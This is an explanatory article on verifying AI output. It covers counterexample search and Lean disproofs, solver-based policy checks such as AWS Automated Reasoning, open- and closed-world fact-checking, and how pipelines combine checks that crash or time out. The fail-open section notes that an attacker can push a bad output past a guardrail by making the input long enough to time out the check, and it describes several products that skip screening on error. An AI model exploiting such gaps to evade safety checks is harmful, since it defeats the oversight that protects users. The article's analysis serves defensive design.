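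Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained two small models to find counterexamples and prove that they work. One, with 8 billion parameters, proposes a candidate, and the other, with 7 billion, writes the Lean proof. The only existing collection of counterexample problems had just 1,216 entries, all in ordinary language, so they made new problems from theorems that already had proofs.

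Each theorem has the form "if H₁ and H₂, then C". Dropping H₁ leaves "if H₂, then C", which may be false. The task is to find an x for which H₂ is true and C is false. One of their examples is about a sequence in which

x(14) = x(13) − x(12) + x(11) − x(10),

with x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211 and x(12) = 375. So x(14) is always x(13) + 103. The original theorem states that if x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. Without the condition on x(13), the conclusion can fail, and a counterexample needs x(13) = 420 and x(14) = 523.

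Even a simple statement is easy to negate incorrectly. In this example, an earlier draft of the paper defined a counterexample as a sequence with x(14) ≠ 523, which agrees with the conclusion instead of contradicting it.

Li and colleagues produced 575,039 candidate problems from 321,929 theorems. They warn that a candidate may have no counterexample. They used Lean to remove conditions that the original proof did not use before dropping any others, but a proof may use a condition that the theorem does not need. For example, a proof of "if n is even, then n² + n is even" might rely on n being even. Dropping that condition gives statement A, which is true, so a model has not failed if it finds no counterexample to a candidate like this.

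Training on hard problems is difficult because a model that never succeeds receives no reward and learns nothing. Li and colleagues therefore added a smaller reward. A real counterexample must violate the dropped condition H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it and C would hold. The reward was

r = 0.8 × (Lean accepts a proof that H₂ holds and C fails) + 0.2 × (Lean accepts a proof that H₁ fails),

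where each bracket is 1 or 0. Violating H₁ does not by itself make a case a counterexample, but it gives the model something to learn from. On 3,000 problems that they had kept out of training, the two rewards together led to a success rate of about 49 percent with one attempt and 54 percent with nine. With only the main reward, the rates were 43 and 47 percent.

They then compared the trained models with nine others on three new benchmarks. For-Counter has 1,058 problems based on textbooks of counterexamples. Veri-Formalize has 3,000 faulty translations of correct theorems, and Veri-Reason has 3,000 problems taken from the reasoning steps of an automated prover.

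| Benchmark | Best other model, one attempt | Trained models, one attempt | Best other model, nine attempts | Trained models, nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-Counter | 127 | 222 | 224 | 302 |
| Veri-Reason | 144 | 213 | 234 | 295 |
| Veri-Formalize | 111 | 174 | 249 | 313 |

The improvement over the best other model was 47 to 74 percent with one attempt and 25 to 34 percent with nine, so some of the advantage came from finding the same counterexamples in fewer attempts.

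Most of the improvement came from better proof writing. On For-Counter, the untrained pair solved 14.1 percent of the problems in one attempt. Training only the model that proposes cases raised this to 15.2 percent, and training only the one that writes proofs raised it to 19.1 percent. The proof-writing model often used a different case from the one proposed. Such a proof is still a valid refutation if Lean accepts it, but it rewards the case-proposing model for a guess that may have been wrong.

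After nine attempts, the trained models left 756 of the 1,058 textbook problems unsolved. If all 1,058 have counterexamples, the search finds about 29 percent of them. By the earlier probability formula, a failed search would then lower the chance that a claim is false only from 20 percent to about 15 percent. The true success rate may be higher because the benchmark contains some inaccurate translations. Newer and much larger models also do far better on harder problems.

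### Trying both directions

When it is unknown whether a claim is true, a pipeline can search for a proof and a disproof at the same time. If it divides its time equally between them, the search takes at most twice as long as searching only in the right direction. Google DeepMind prepared AlphaProof for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by having it prove or disprove millions of problems. This suits automatically translated problems, many of which are false as written, because the prover can still learn from disproving a false statement.

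A later system, AlphaProof Nexus, uses AlphaProof for parts of a proof and can either prove or refute a conjecture from a single formal statement. As Adamczewski explains in *OEIS Open* (2026), the statement asserts that the conjecture is equivalent to a truth value, which the system can edit. Proving the equivalence proves the conjecture if the value is set to "True" and refutes it if the value is set to "False".

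The h1 prover works on one file in a single loop instead of running two searches. It starts by trying to prove the statement and may switch to trying to disprove it. Under the detailed instructions that Moalla and colleagues published, the model may switch only when it has a concrete counterexample that it can build and check in Lean, or a rigorous proof of the negation. The proof's difficulty, the problem's reputation and a half-remembered result from the literature are not valid reasons to switch. The instructions call "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy.

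They also specify that the model should write the disproof by negating the whole original theorem, with all its conditions inside the negation. For B, this gives "it is not true that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n", which n = 40 proves. Moving the "not" inside gives "n² + n + 41 is not prime for any n", which is false because n = 0 gives 41, which is prime.

A second model summarises each attempt for the next one. If the prover judged the theorem false, the summary must report this as the prover's judgement, not as a fact. Otherwise a wrong guess could pass from one summary to the next until the prover stopped checking it. h1's validator must still accept the final disproof, regardless of the models' judgements.

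h1 settled eight of the 236 statements selected as open problems, all by proving them. The disproofs that Moalla and colleagues describe exposed mistranslations. One was a disproof of a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a condition.

### Proved, disproved and unresolved conjectures

Disproofs were much more common in OEIS Open, which tests general-purpose language models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A Google DeepMind team had translated the conjectures into Lean, and a model settles one by proving either the formal statement or its negation.

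With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures and left 345 unresolved. Adamczewski reported in a mailing list post, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), that all the experiments together settled 160, leaving 332 unresolved. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random subset of 100, with $200 for each conjecture. Three other models ran three times each on the same subset and settled between 28 and 41 per run, with roughly equal numbers of proofs and disproofs.

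Among the 20 conjectures that cost the most to settle, the models proved 14 and disproved six. The balance is different again for Paul Erdős's problems, of which Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 336 proved, 139 disproved, 101 solved in some other way and 645 open in October 2026. The share of false claims therefore depends heavily on where the claims come from. The settled cases are also an imperfect guide to the unresolved ones, because the settled cases were the easiest for people and programs.

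Several of the disproofs rest on cases that nobody would find by trying a few thousand values.

| Sequence | Case that refutes the conjecture | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A263001 | n = 51,156 | $41 |
| A261876 | n = 69,383 | $39 |
| A046969 | n = 236,791 | $39 |
| A232616 | n = 550,172 | $56 |
| A270994 | n = 162,178,349,052,694 | $3 |

Checking such a case can take work. Sequence A261876 counts the ways to write n as x² + y² + z² + w² with yz(5x² + 7y² + 9z²) a perfect square. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured which values of n can be written this way exactly once, and 69,383 was not among them. But it can be, as 187² + 147² + 6² + 113². The sum is easy to check, but refuting the conjecture also requires showing that there is no second way, which the Lean proof does by going through 34,692 candidates.

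The last case in the table needs a proof as well as a calculation. A Sierpiński number is an odd number k for which k × 2ᵐ + 1 is not prime for any positive whole number m. The conjecture was that no Sierpiński number lies between two particular ones. Testing values of m one at a time could never confirm that a number between them is Sierpiński, because there are infinitely many values. The disproof takes one such k, sorts the values of m by their remainder after division by 96, and shows that for each remainder, one of eight fixed primes divides k × 2ᵐ + 1.

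Some of the other disproofs refute only the formal translation of the conjecture. A model "disproved" one conjecture about positive whole numbers using n = 0, which the formal statement allowed. Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5. That includes the $3 disproof in the table, although its 15-digit counterexample does not look like an overlooked edge case.

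Spending more money may settle an unresolved conjecture. Adamczewski found that each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of settled conjectures by about ten percentage points, with no clear sign of levelling off at $200.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Finding a counterexample is much harder than checking one, especially for the Jacobian conjecture. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Ludwig Kraus proposed a version of the conjecture in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its current form in 1939. It concerns functions that move each point to another point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much the function stretches space near a point, and its sign shows whether the function preserves or reverses orientation. What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026)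 states the conjecture precisely: if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function has an inverse that is also made of polynomials.

A nonzero determinant guarantees an inverse near each point. The Jacobian conjecture was that these local inverses always fit together into one inverse for the whole space. A counterexample therefore needs a constant nonzero determinant and two points that the function sends to the same place. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* points out that it is easy to write down functions with either property but hard to find one with both.

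In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a function that has both, which came out of work by the AI system Claude Fable. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A blind search would have had little chance of finding it. Three polynomials of degree up to 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ functions to try, and this one has larger coefficients, so it would not be among them.

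Checking it takes a few minutes. Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, gives two points that the function sends to the same place, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). For the first, x and y are 0, so the three coordinates are −1/4, 0 and 0. For the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The coordinates are then

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

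The other half of the check is to compute the determinant, a long but routine calculation that gives −2 at every point.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed both halves in Isabelle. They also extended the result to every higher dimension by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged. Their proof does not cover the two-dimensional case, which needs a separate argument.

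This refutation is unlikely to be the result of a mistranslation. The *Formal Conjectures* collection contained a Lean version of the conjecture before anyone announced the counterexample, and a formal proof confirmed that this version is false.

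## Claims that the rules or documents do not settle

Many claims in AI output have to be checked against rules or documents rather than proved mathematically. Whether an employee can take parental leave, for example, depends on her employer's rules, and checking that a school opened in 1920 requires documents about the school. The checker compares each claim with a fixed set of premises. It can finish within its time limit and still leave the claim undecided, because the premises neither prove nor disprove it.

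### Implied, contradicted or neither

Premises imply a claim if the claim is true in every situation where the premises are true. They contradict the claim if it is false in every such situation. Otherwise, the claim is true in some of these situations and false in others, and its status in the SZS list is NoConsequence.

An SMT solver can separate these cases with two queries. The first asks whether the premises and the claim can be true together, and the second asks the same about the premises and the claim's negation. Suppose an employer's rules make people eligible for parental leave if they work full-time and have more than 12 months' service, and make everyone else ineligible. Nobody can be both full-time and part-time. A chatbot tells four employees that they are eligible:

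| What the employee has told the chatbot | Premises with the claim | Premises with its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| full-time, 18 months | sat | unsat | implied |
| full-time, 3 months | unsat | sat | contradicted |
| 18 months, hours not mentioned | sat | sat | neither |
| both full-time and part-time, 18 months | unsat | unsat | contradictory premises |

For the third employee, the solver satisfies the first query by making her full-time and the second by making her part-time.

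A checker that runs only one of the queries cannot tell some of these cases apart. If it runs only the second and treats "unsat" as proof, it passes the fourth answer, because contradictory premises imply everything. If it runs only the first and treats "sat" as a pass, it passes the third answer, although the employee may work part-time. An "unknown" result can still leave partial information. If the first query returns "sat" and the second returns "unknown", the claim does not contradict the premises, but it may or may not follow from them.

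### Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services sells a check of this kind as part of Amazon Bedrock, its service for building applications on AI models. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, a customer starts with a document such as an HR handbook, and the service turns it into a policy made of variables and formal rules. One rule might be:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
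```

This means that anyone who works full-time and has more than 12 months' service is eligible.

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises and claims. If an employee writes that she is full-time and has been there for 18 months, the premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18. If the chatbot answers that she can take leave, the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations are equivalent, and the customer sets the threshold it must meet. If four out of five models agree, the score is 0.8. This meets a threshold of 0.75, so their translation goes to the solver, which returns a definite result, but if the threshold were 0.9, the exchange would come back as ambiguous.

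Models that agree on a translation may all be making the same mistake. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance.

The service can return seven results:

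| Result | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | the premises and rules imply the claim | show the response and log the supporting rules |
| INVALID | the premises and rules contradict the claim | block the response, or have the model rewrite it using the rules it broke |
| SATISFIABLE | the claim could be true or false | ask the user for the missing facts, add the missing conditions to the response, or show it with a caveat |
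| IMPOSSIBLE | the premises conflict with each other, or the rules do | look for a contradiction in the input, then in the policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | too few models agreed on a translation | ask the user to clarify, or improve the descriptions of the variables |
| TOO_COMPLEX | the input was too much to process within the time limit | shorten the input or simplify the policy |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | some or all of the text has no translation into the policy's variables | add variables if the text is relevant, or filter it out if it is off-topic |

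For a finding of INVALID, AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* also requires that some different claim be consistent with the premises and the policy. Like the second query in the table of employees, this condition distinguishes a contradicted claim from contradictory premises.

With the employer's full rules, the first three employees' answers are VALID, INVALID and SATISFIABLE. For a SATISFIABLE result, the service also returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. The third employee's scenarios would differ in isFullTime, so the application can ask whether she works full-time.

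The second employee's result depends on the half of the rules that makes everyone else ineligible, which the formal rule above does not include. That rule implies nothing about someone with three months' service, so on its own it would make the answer SATISFIABLE. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives a similar case as an example of INVALID. Its policy gives parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, and the response grants leave after three months. The example works only if the policy means that nobody else gets leave. People usually assume this, but a solver can apply it only if it is included in the rules.

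Policies can also contain the opposite kind of error. If someone enters eligibleForParentalLeave as a rule with no conditions, the solver treats every employee as eligible. It then returns IMPOSSIBLE for any input that mentions an ineligible employee, even if the input is sensible.

A VALID result covers only the parts of the text that the models could translate. AWS gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may come out as VALID. The service will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but the application has to check for it.

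One response can contain several claims, and its overall result is the worst result among them. The order from worst to best is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE, VALID. A response with one ambiguous claim and one contradicted claim is therefore TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS overall, and an application that reads only the overall result will miss the contradiction.

### When silence counts as a denial

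Reading "employees with a year of service get leave" as "nobody else does" relies on the closed-world assumption, under which any claim the premises do not state or imply is false. Under the open-world assumption, such a claim is unknown.

The closed-world assumption is justified when the source is complete for the kind of fact in question. If a railway timetable lists every train and has no entry for 3:15, no train leaves at 3:15. But a biography leaves out most of a person's life, so someone whose biography doesn't mention a sister may still have one.

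The choice between closed-world and open-world checking affects verdicts on both positive and negative claims. If the timetable has no 3:15 entry, a closed-world checker labels "a train leaves at 3:15" contradicted and "no train leaves at 3:15" implied, while an open-world checker labels both unsettled. New entries can also reverse closed-world verdicts. If the railway adds a 3:15 train to the timetable, the first claim changes from contradicted to implied. Under ordinary logical implication, by contrast, adding premises never undoes an implication.

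A single check may need both assumptions. An employer's handbook is probably complete about who is entitled to leave, but an employee's message does not fully describe the employee. If a checker applied the closed-world assumption to the third employee's message, it would conclude that she does not work full-time and reject a claim that may be true. It would also conclude that she does not work part-time, since she did not mention that either. If the rules require everyone to be one or the other, the premises would then contradict each other.

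Most sources are less complete than a timetable but more complete than a biography. The formula for a failed proof search applies here too, with s as the share of true claims of a given kind that the source includes. The larger s is, the more a claim's absence from the source counts against it. The closed-world assumption is that s equals 1.

### Two rules for a search that finds nothing

Automated fact-checkers compare claims with documents, and many use the three labels introduced by the FEVER dataset in 2018: supported, refuted and not enough information. Two projects from 2026 apply different labels when a search finds nothing about a claim.

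In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. To check an article, a second model extracts up to ten factual claims from it. The system then retrieves evidence using only the name of the article's subject, so the article's contents cannot influence the search. The second model labels each claim supported, refuted or insufficient, and may use "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. For example, a claim that a school opened in 1920 is labeled refuted if the evidence gives 1850 as the opening year, but insufficient if the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris and teaches art.

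A program enforces the rule by changing "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the model's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This changed 2.3 percent of the refuted verdicts. A human annotator agreed with 82 percent of a sample of refuted verdicts based on Wikipedia, compared with 94 percent of the insufficient ones, so some mistakes probably remained.

Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, define "refute" more broadly. Their system, ProClaim, searches the scientific literature and may refute a claim if the evidence contradicts it or if a thorough search finds nothing to support it. It answers "uncertain" when it finds relevant evidence that does not resolve the question.

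| What the search finds | LLMpedia | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|
| a passage that states the claim | supported | support |
| a passage that contradicts it | refuted | refute |
| nothing about it, after a thorough search | insufficient | refute |
| relevant but incomplete evidence | insufficient | uncertain |

The best argument for LLMpedia's rule is that reference works leave out a great deal, especially about obscure subjects. In a random sample of 1,000 articles by gpt-5-mini, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. It supported 68.4 percent of the claims about those subjects, refuted 1.2 percent and did not settle 30.5 percent. Counting the unsettled claims as refuted would have raised the apparent error rate from 1.2 percent to about 32 percent.

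The project began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed links outwards, so later articles tended to be about more obscure subjects. The share of unsettled claims rose from 4 percent one link from the start to 43 percent six links away, while the refuted share never exceeded 2 percent. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, but their evidence does not establish this. If a model invents a prize for a minor chemist, there is unlikely to be a page stating that the chemist never won it, so the claim will be labelled insufficient, not refuted. The 1.2 percent is better understood as a minimum, and if the labels are right, the real error rate could be as high as about 32 percent.

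The best argument for ProClaim's rule is that scientists seldom publish a paper just to report that two proteins do not interact. Maintainers of an interaction database still have to decide whether to list each interaction, and they need evidence for it. Ai and colleagues compare this to a burden of proof, where a claim is not accepted until evidence establishes it. They specify that "refute" means the evidence does not justify accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. The label therefore suits decisions about what to put in a database, but a user who saw it next to a chatbot's answer would probably think that someone had found evidence against the answer. Recording whether a claim was labelled "refute" because of contrary evidence or for lack of support would avoid this.

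ProClaim's rule also requires the search to be thorough. Ai and colleagues tested this on 406 claims from two databases of protein interactions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the databases on 60.3 percent of the claims when given one abstract chosen by experts, and on 52.2 percent when given five abstracts from a simple search. In both cases it refuted too many claims because it treated a lack of support in a few abstracts as a refutation. ProClaim records the facts it finds and uses them to plan further searches. It stops when a small neural network rates the evidence as sufficient, or after four rounds. It agreed with the two databases on 80 and 78 percent of the claims.

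Those figures do not measure how often ProClaim finds support when it exists. That rate, s, determines how informative an unsuccessful search is. A developer could measure it by running the search on claims that experts have already accepted.

### Decisions without enough evidence

Both designs rely on a language model to recognise when the evidence does not settle a claim. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how often models choose "supports" or "refutes" when they should choose one of the other two options, "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". Most of the claims came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims investigated by fact-checkers. The models received the evidence collected by the dataset's annotators, so a poor search could not explain their mistakes. A second set, VitaminC-Mixed, used evidence from different versions of Wikipedia pages.

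The table shows how often each model chose "supports" or "refutes" on claims that the datasets label as having insufficient or conflicting evidence.

| Model | Insufficient, AVeriTeC | Insufficient, VitaminC-Mixed | Conflicting, AVeriTeC | Conflicting, VitaminC-Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | 38% | 29% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 42% | 30% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 44% | 48% | 24% |
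| Mistral Small 4 | 20% | 48% | 21% | 36% |

The first two columns cover only 35 and 50 claims, so small differences between models mean little. The labels come from the datasets, and Xu did not complete a planned human review of them. The error rates on conflicting evidence may still understate the problem, because the prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples. With a neutral prompt, the error rates on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims rose to between 59 and 64 percent.

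One of those claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The models often identified the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu showed them the same evidence in a new conversation and asked whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both quoted a passage for each side. Retrieving more documents would not have helped with these claims, because the model already had the evidence it needed to answer "conflicting".

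Automatic checkers seem to find it harder to recognise that evidence is insufficient when it is on the right subject. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, checked 193 claims from FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0 with a 9-billion-parameter model. They first gave the system two small collections of about 50 passages each, and then the whole of Wikipedia. It gave 101 correct verdicts both times on the 128 claims that the datasets label as supported or refuted, but its correct verdicts on the 65 claims labelled "not enough information" fell from 49 to 14.

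For 39 of those 65 claims, the small collections had contained nothing about the subject. Wikipedia did have a page on the subject, and with it the model tended to reach a verdict even though the page did not settle the claim. Of the 51 errors, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" and three were technical failures. Some of the 48 may be correct, since the annotators could have missed a relevant page. Still, a test will make a checker look better than it is if the documents are irrelevant every time the right answer is "not enough information".

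In their study of roles and model sizes, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims with passages written for other claims on related topics. The systems they tested still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 percent of the claims. A few of these verdicts may have come from the models' own knowledge.

### "Not enough information" when the evidence is there

The opposite mistake is also common. In tests with the small collections, and with AVeriTeC's own evidence for another 100 claims, the system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the datasets label as supported or refuted. For 33 of these claims, it had retrieved all the evidence the annotators relied on. The model abstained on 15 of the 33, and automatic validation rules replaced its verdict with "not enough information" on the other 18.

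One validation rule ran a second check on who had made a statement whenever a claim contained words such as "said" or "declared". It mistook the noun "states" for one of these words in a claim that 35 percent of Nigeria's revenue "goes to states". This rule overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had matched the dataset's label. Another rule caught replies in which the model's reasoning contradicted its verdict. For a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, the model found the right passage and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule detected the mismatch, but the system then recorded that there was not enough information, even though the model had found it.

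Some of the model's abstentions depend on whether the checker assumes an open or a closed world. One claim said that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, while the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators labelled the claim refuted, which treats the stated genre as the only one. The model answered "not enough information", which is right under the open-world assumption, since a film can belong to both genres. In a rough classification made with an AI model's help, five of the 15 abstentions were of this kind. In another four, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted that as a refutation, but the model answered that the passages did not address the event itself. A developer who wants such claims refuted has to state that policy explicitly, because reading the evidence more accurately will not lead the model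 to refute them.

A larger model may be more likely to answer "not enough information" when the evidence is sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues gave two sizes of the same model the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with unrelated passages. The 9-billion-parameter version answered "not enough information" on 93 claims, and the dataset agreed on 33 of them. The 27-billion-parameter version gave that answer on 151, and the dataset agreed on 38. Overall, the larger version was right on 156 claims and the smaller one on 186. A pipeline that took the larger model's "not enough information" to mean that the evidence was insufficient would have been wrong about three times in four on this sample.

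## Combining results when some checks do not finish

A pipeline may have to decide when only some of its checks have produced a verdict. Suppose a model reports that a company's revenue grew by 12 percent last year. A calculator confirms the arithmetic and a document checker finds both revenue figures in the company's filings, but the check on whether both figures cover a full year times out. The answer has passed two checks and failed none, so the decision depends on what the pipeline records for the one that timed out.

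### Where "undecided" gets lost

Many evaluation tools record a score of zero when a check does not finish. In Thinking Machines' software for training and testing models, a grader may fail to produce a score because a judge model's reply is unreadable or a test environment crashes. *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError* specifies that the example then counts as a failure, with a reward of 0. A separate field holds the error, but anyone who averages the rewards counts a crash as a wrong answer. Microsoft's *Grader* describes a similar tool, which retries a failed call to its judge model up to twice and then returns a score of 0 with the error attached.

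Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, instead calculates accuracy using only the answers it could score. *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four answers. One is correct, one is incorrect, the scoring program crashes on the third, and the grader's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because one of the two scored answers is correct. Counting the other two as wrong would give 1/4. If the tested model ignores the required answer format, Inspect counts the answer as incorrect, since the model caused that failure. Inspect also reports how many answers went unscored. Readers need that number because graders may fail more often on difficult answers, and the accuracy would then describe mostly easy ones.

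Voting can override a checker that reports "undecided." In Xu's tests on conflicting evidence, panels of three models wrongly chose "supports" or "refutes" in 27 cases where all three models returned a vote. In 13 of those cases, two models outvoted one that had declined to take a side. Xu also tried letting the panel take a side only if no model reported a conflict. That rule caught 89 percent of the conflicting claims, but it was right on only 67 percent of the claims with a clear answer, compared with 78 percent for a direct verdict.

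### Fail open and fail closed

When a check does not finish and the pipeline has to act at once, it can fail closed, rejecting the output, or fail open, letting it through. Failing closed makes sense when a wrong output could do lasting damage and a delay would do little harm. If a check crashes while an AI agent is preparing to delete a customer's records, an hour's wait is a minor problem, but a mistaken deletion may be permanent. Failing open makes sense when mistakes are minor and people need the service to keep running. If a recipe assistant fails closed, for example, people can't use it whenever its checker is down. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, cites the need to keep services running as the reason for a setting that blocks violations but lets requests through if the check has an error.

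The share of wrong outputs matters too. If checks crash at random and 2 percent of outputs are wrong, failing closed rejects 49 correct outputs for every wrong one it stops. But crashes are not always random. An attacker who knows that a pipeline fails open can try to get a bad output through by making the input so long that the check times out.

Some deployed services fail open, meaning that they continue when a check fails to run. OpenAI's Guardrails software lets developers check a model's inputs and outputs for problems such as harmful content and factual errors. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check fails to run, the system by default continues and returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it returns when a check finds no problem. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although the system is failing open. Developers can instead choose a strict mode that raises an error.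 Google's Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for Gemini models, also fails open. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that the platform skips the screening if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, and warns that this can let unscreened text through.

Defaults can differ even within one product. The gateway LiteLLM supports a check called XecGuard, which can compare responses with documents. In one example, it blocks a response that calls Peggy Seeger British when the document says she is American. By default, the gateway blocks the request if XecGuard's service is unreachable. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes another check for the same gateway, which has a 30-second time limit and lets the request through if the check doesn't finish. Fiddler offers a check that, by default, blocks the request if the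 service is unreachable but lets it through if one of the service's internal checks times out.

When a crashed check returns "false", the effect depends on the question the check was answering. "False" lets the output pass if the question was "Did the check find a problem?" but blocks it if the question was "Did the checker approve?" A developer who makes every crashed check return "false" may therefore make one part of a pipeline fail open and another fail closed. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) uses a language-model checker of the first kind and counts an unreadable verdict as no flag, because a monitor that produced no verdict would not raise an alarm.

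### Three-valued logic

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene set out rules for combining statements when some of them have no known truth value. The order of A and B makes no difference, so six rows cover every case:

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | undecided | undecided | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
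| undecided | false | false | undecided |
| false | false | false | false |

Each entry comes from replacing "undecided" first with "true" and then with "false". If both replacements give the same result, that result is the entry. Otherwise, the entry is "undecided". For example, "false and undecided" is false either way, but "true and undecided" could turn out true or false, so it stays undecided.

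A panel of three verifiers that requires unanimity approves an output only if all three approve. If two approve and the third crashes, the result is "true and true and undecided", which is undecided. A pipeline that stores the crash as a rejection computes "true and true and false" and rejects the output. If the second verifier had rejected the output, the panel would reject it regardless of the third's result.

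"Or" describes a pipeline that accepts a claim if either of two provers finds a proof, even if the other crashes. If neither finds a proof, both results are undecided, and so is the combined result.

The same reasoning works for majority votes. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that in Inspect a grade wins only if more than half of the full panel gives it, and a missing grade does not lower that threshold. With three graders, two votes for "correct" win even if the third grader fails. One vote for "correct", one for "incorrect" and one failure leave the answer unscored. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), a panel with too few matching verdicts aborts and records the lack of agreement as the reason. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which is about matching patients to clinical trials, uses a stricter rule for its reference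 labels. If any of five judgements fails, the label is undefined, even if the other four agree. This discards some cases that the remaining judgements could have decided, so that every label rests on five judgements.

Kleene's tables don't account for how statements relate to each other. For example, "x³ + y³ = z³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, or it does not" must be true. But if a search doesn't settle whether the equation has a solution, both halves are undecided, and the table makes the whole sentence undecided.

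*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks financial answers, such as the one about revenue growth, and combines the results with a rule that works like Kleene's "and". The checks cover dates, sources, comparability, arithmetic and the definitions of financial measures. The system accepts an answer if every applicable check passes, rejects it if any check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. A correct calculation therefore cannot make up for a missing source. A language model extracts the figures and quotes the passages they come from, and a program discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence. The answer then lacks support, but this does not count as proof that it is wrong.

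In a test on answers by financial agents, 76.7 percent of the answers FinVerify accepted were correct, compared with 56.4 percent for a language-model judge. Among answers that FinVerify could check against official company filings, 99.8 percent of those it accepted were correct. FinVerify abstained more often than the judge, and it reached a verdict on 81.2 percent of the answers in the first set.

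### How often a unanimous panel can approve

Suppose each of k verifiers fails to answer with probability a, independently of the others. Then all of them answer with probability (1 − a)ᵏ. If approval must be unanimous and a missing vote counts as a rejection, the panel can approve an output only when every verifier answers. For k = 3 and a = 0.1, the probability of this is 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the panel cannot approve about 27 percent of outputs, however good they are.

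| | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| a = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| a = 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Failure rates this high do occur. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) compares four kinds of verifier on abstracted records of agents' work. The verifiers reached a verdict on 98.7, 93.3, 80.4 and 67.3 percent of cases. If their failures were independent, a panel with one verifier of each kind would return all four verdicts in only about half of cases.

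Verifiers that do answer also make mistakes. If each of three verifiers independently approves a correct output 95 percent of the time, a panel that requires all three approvals rejects about 14 percent of correct outputs. If each verifier also has a 10 percent chance of not answering (a = 0.1) and missing votes count as rejections, the panel rejects about 37 percent.

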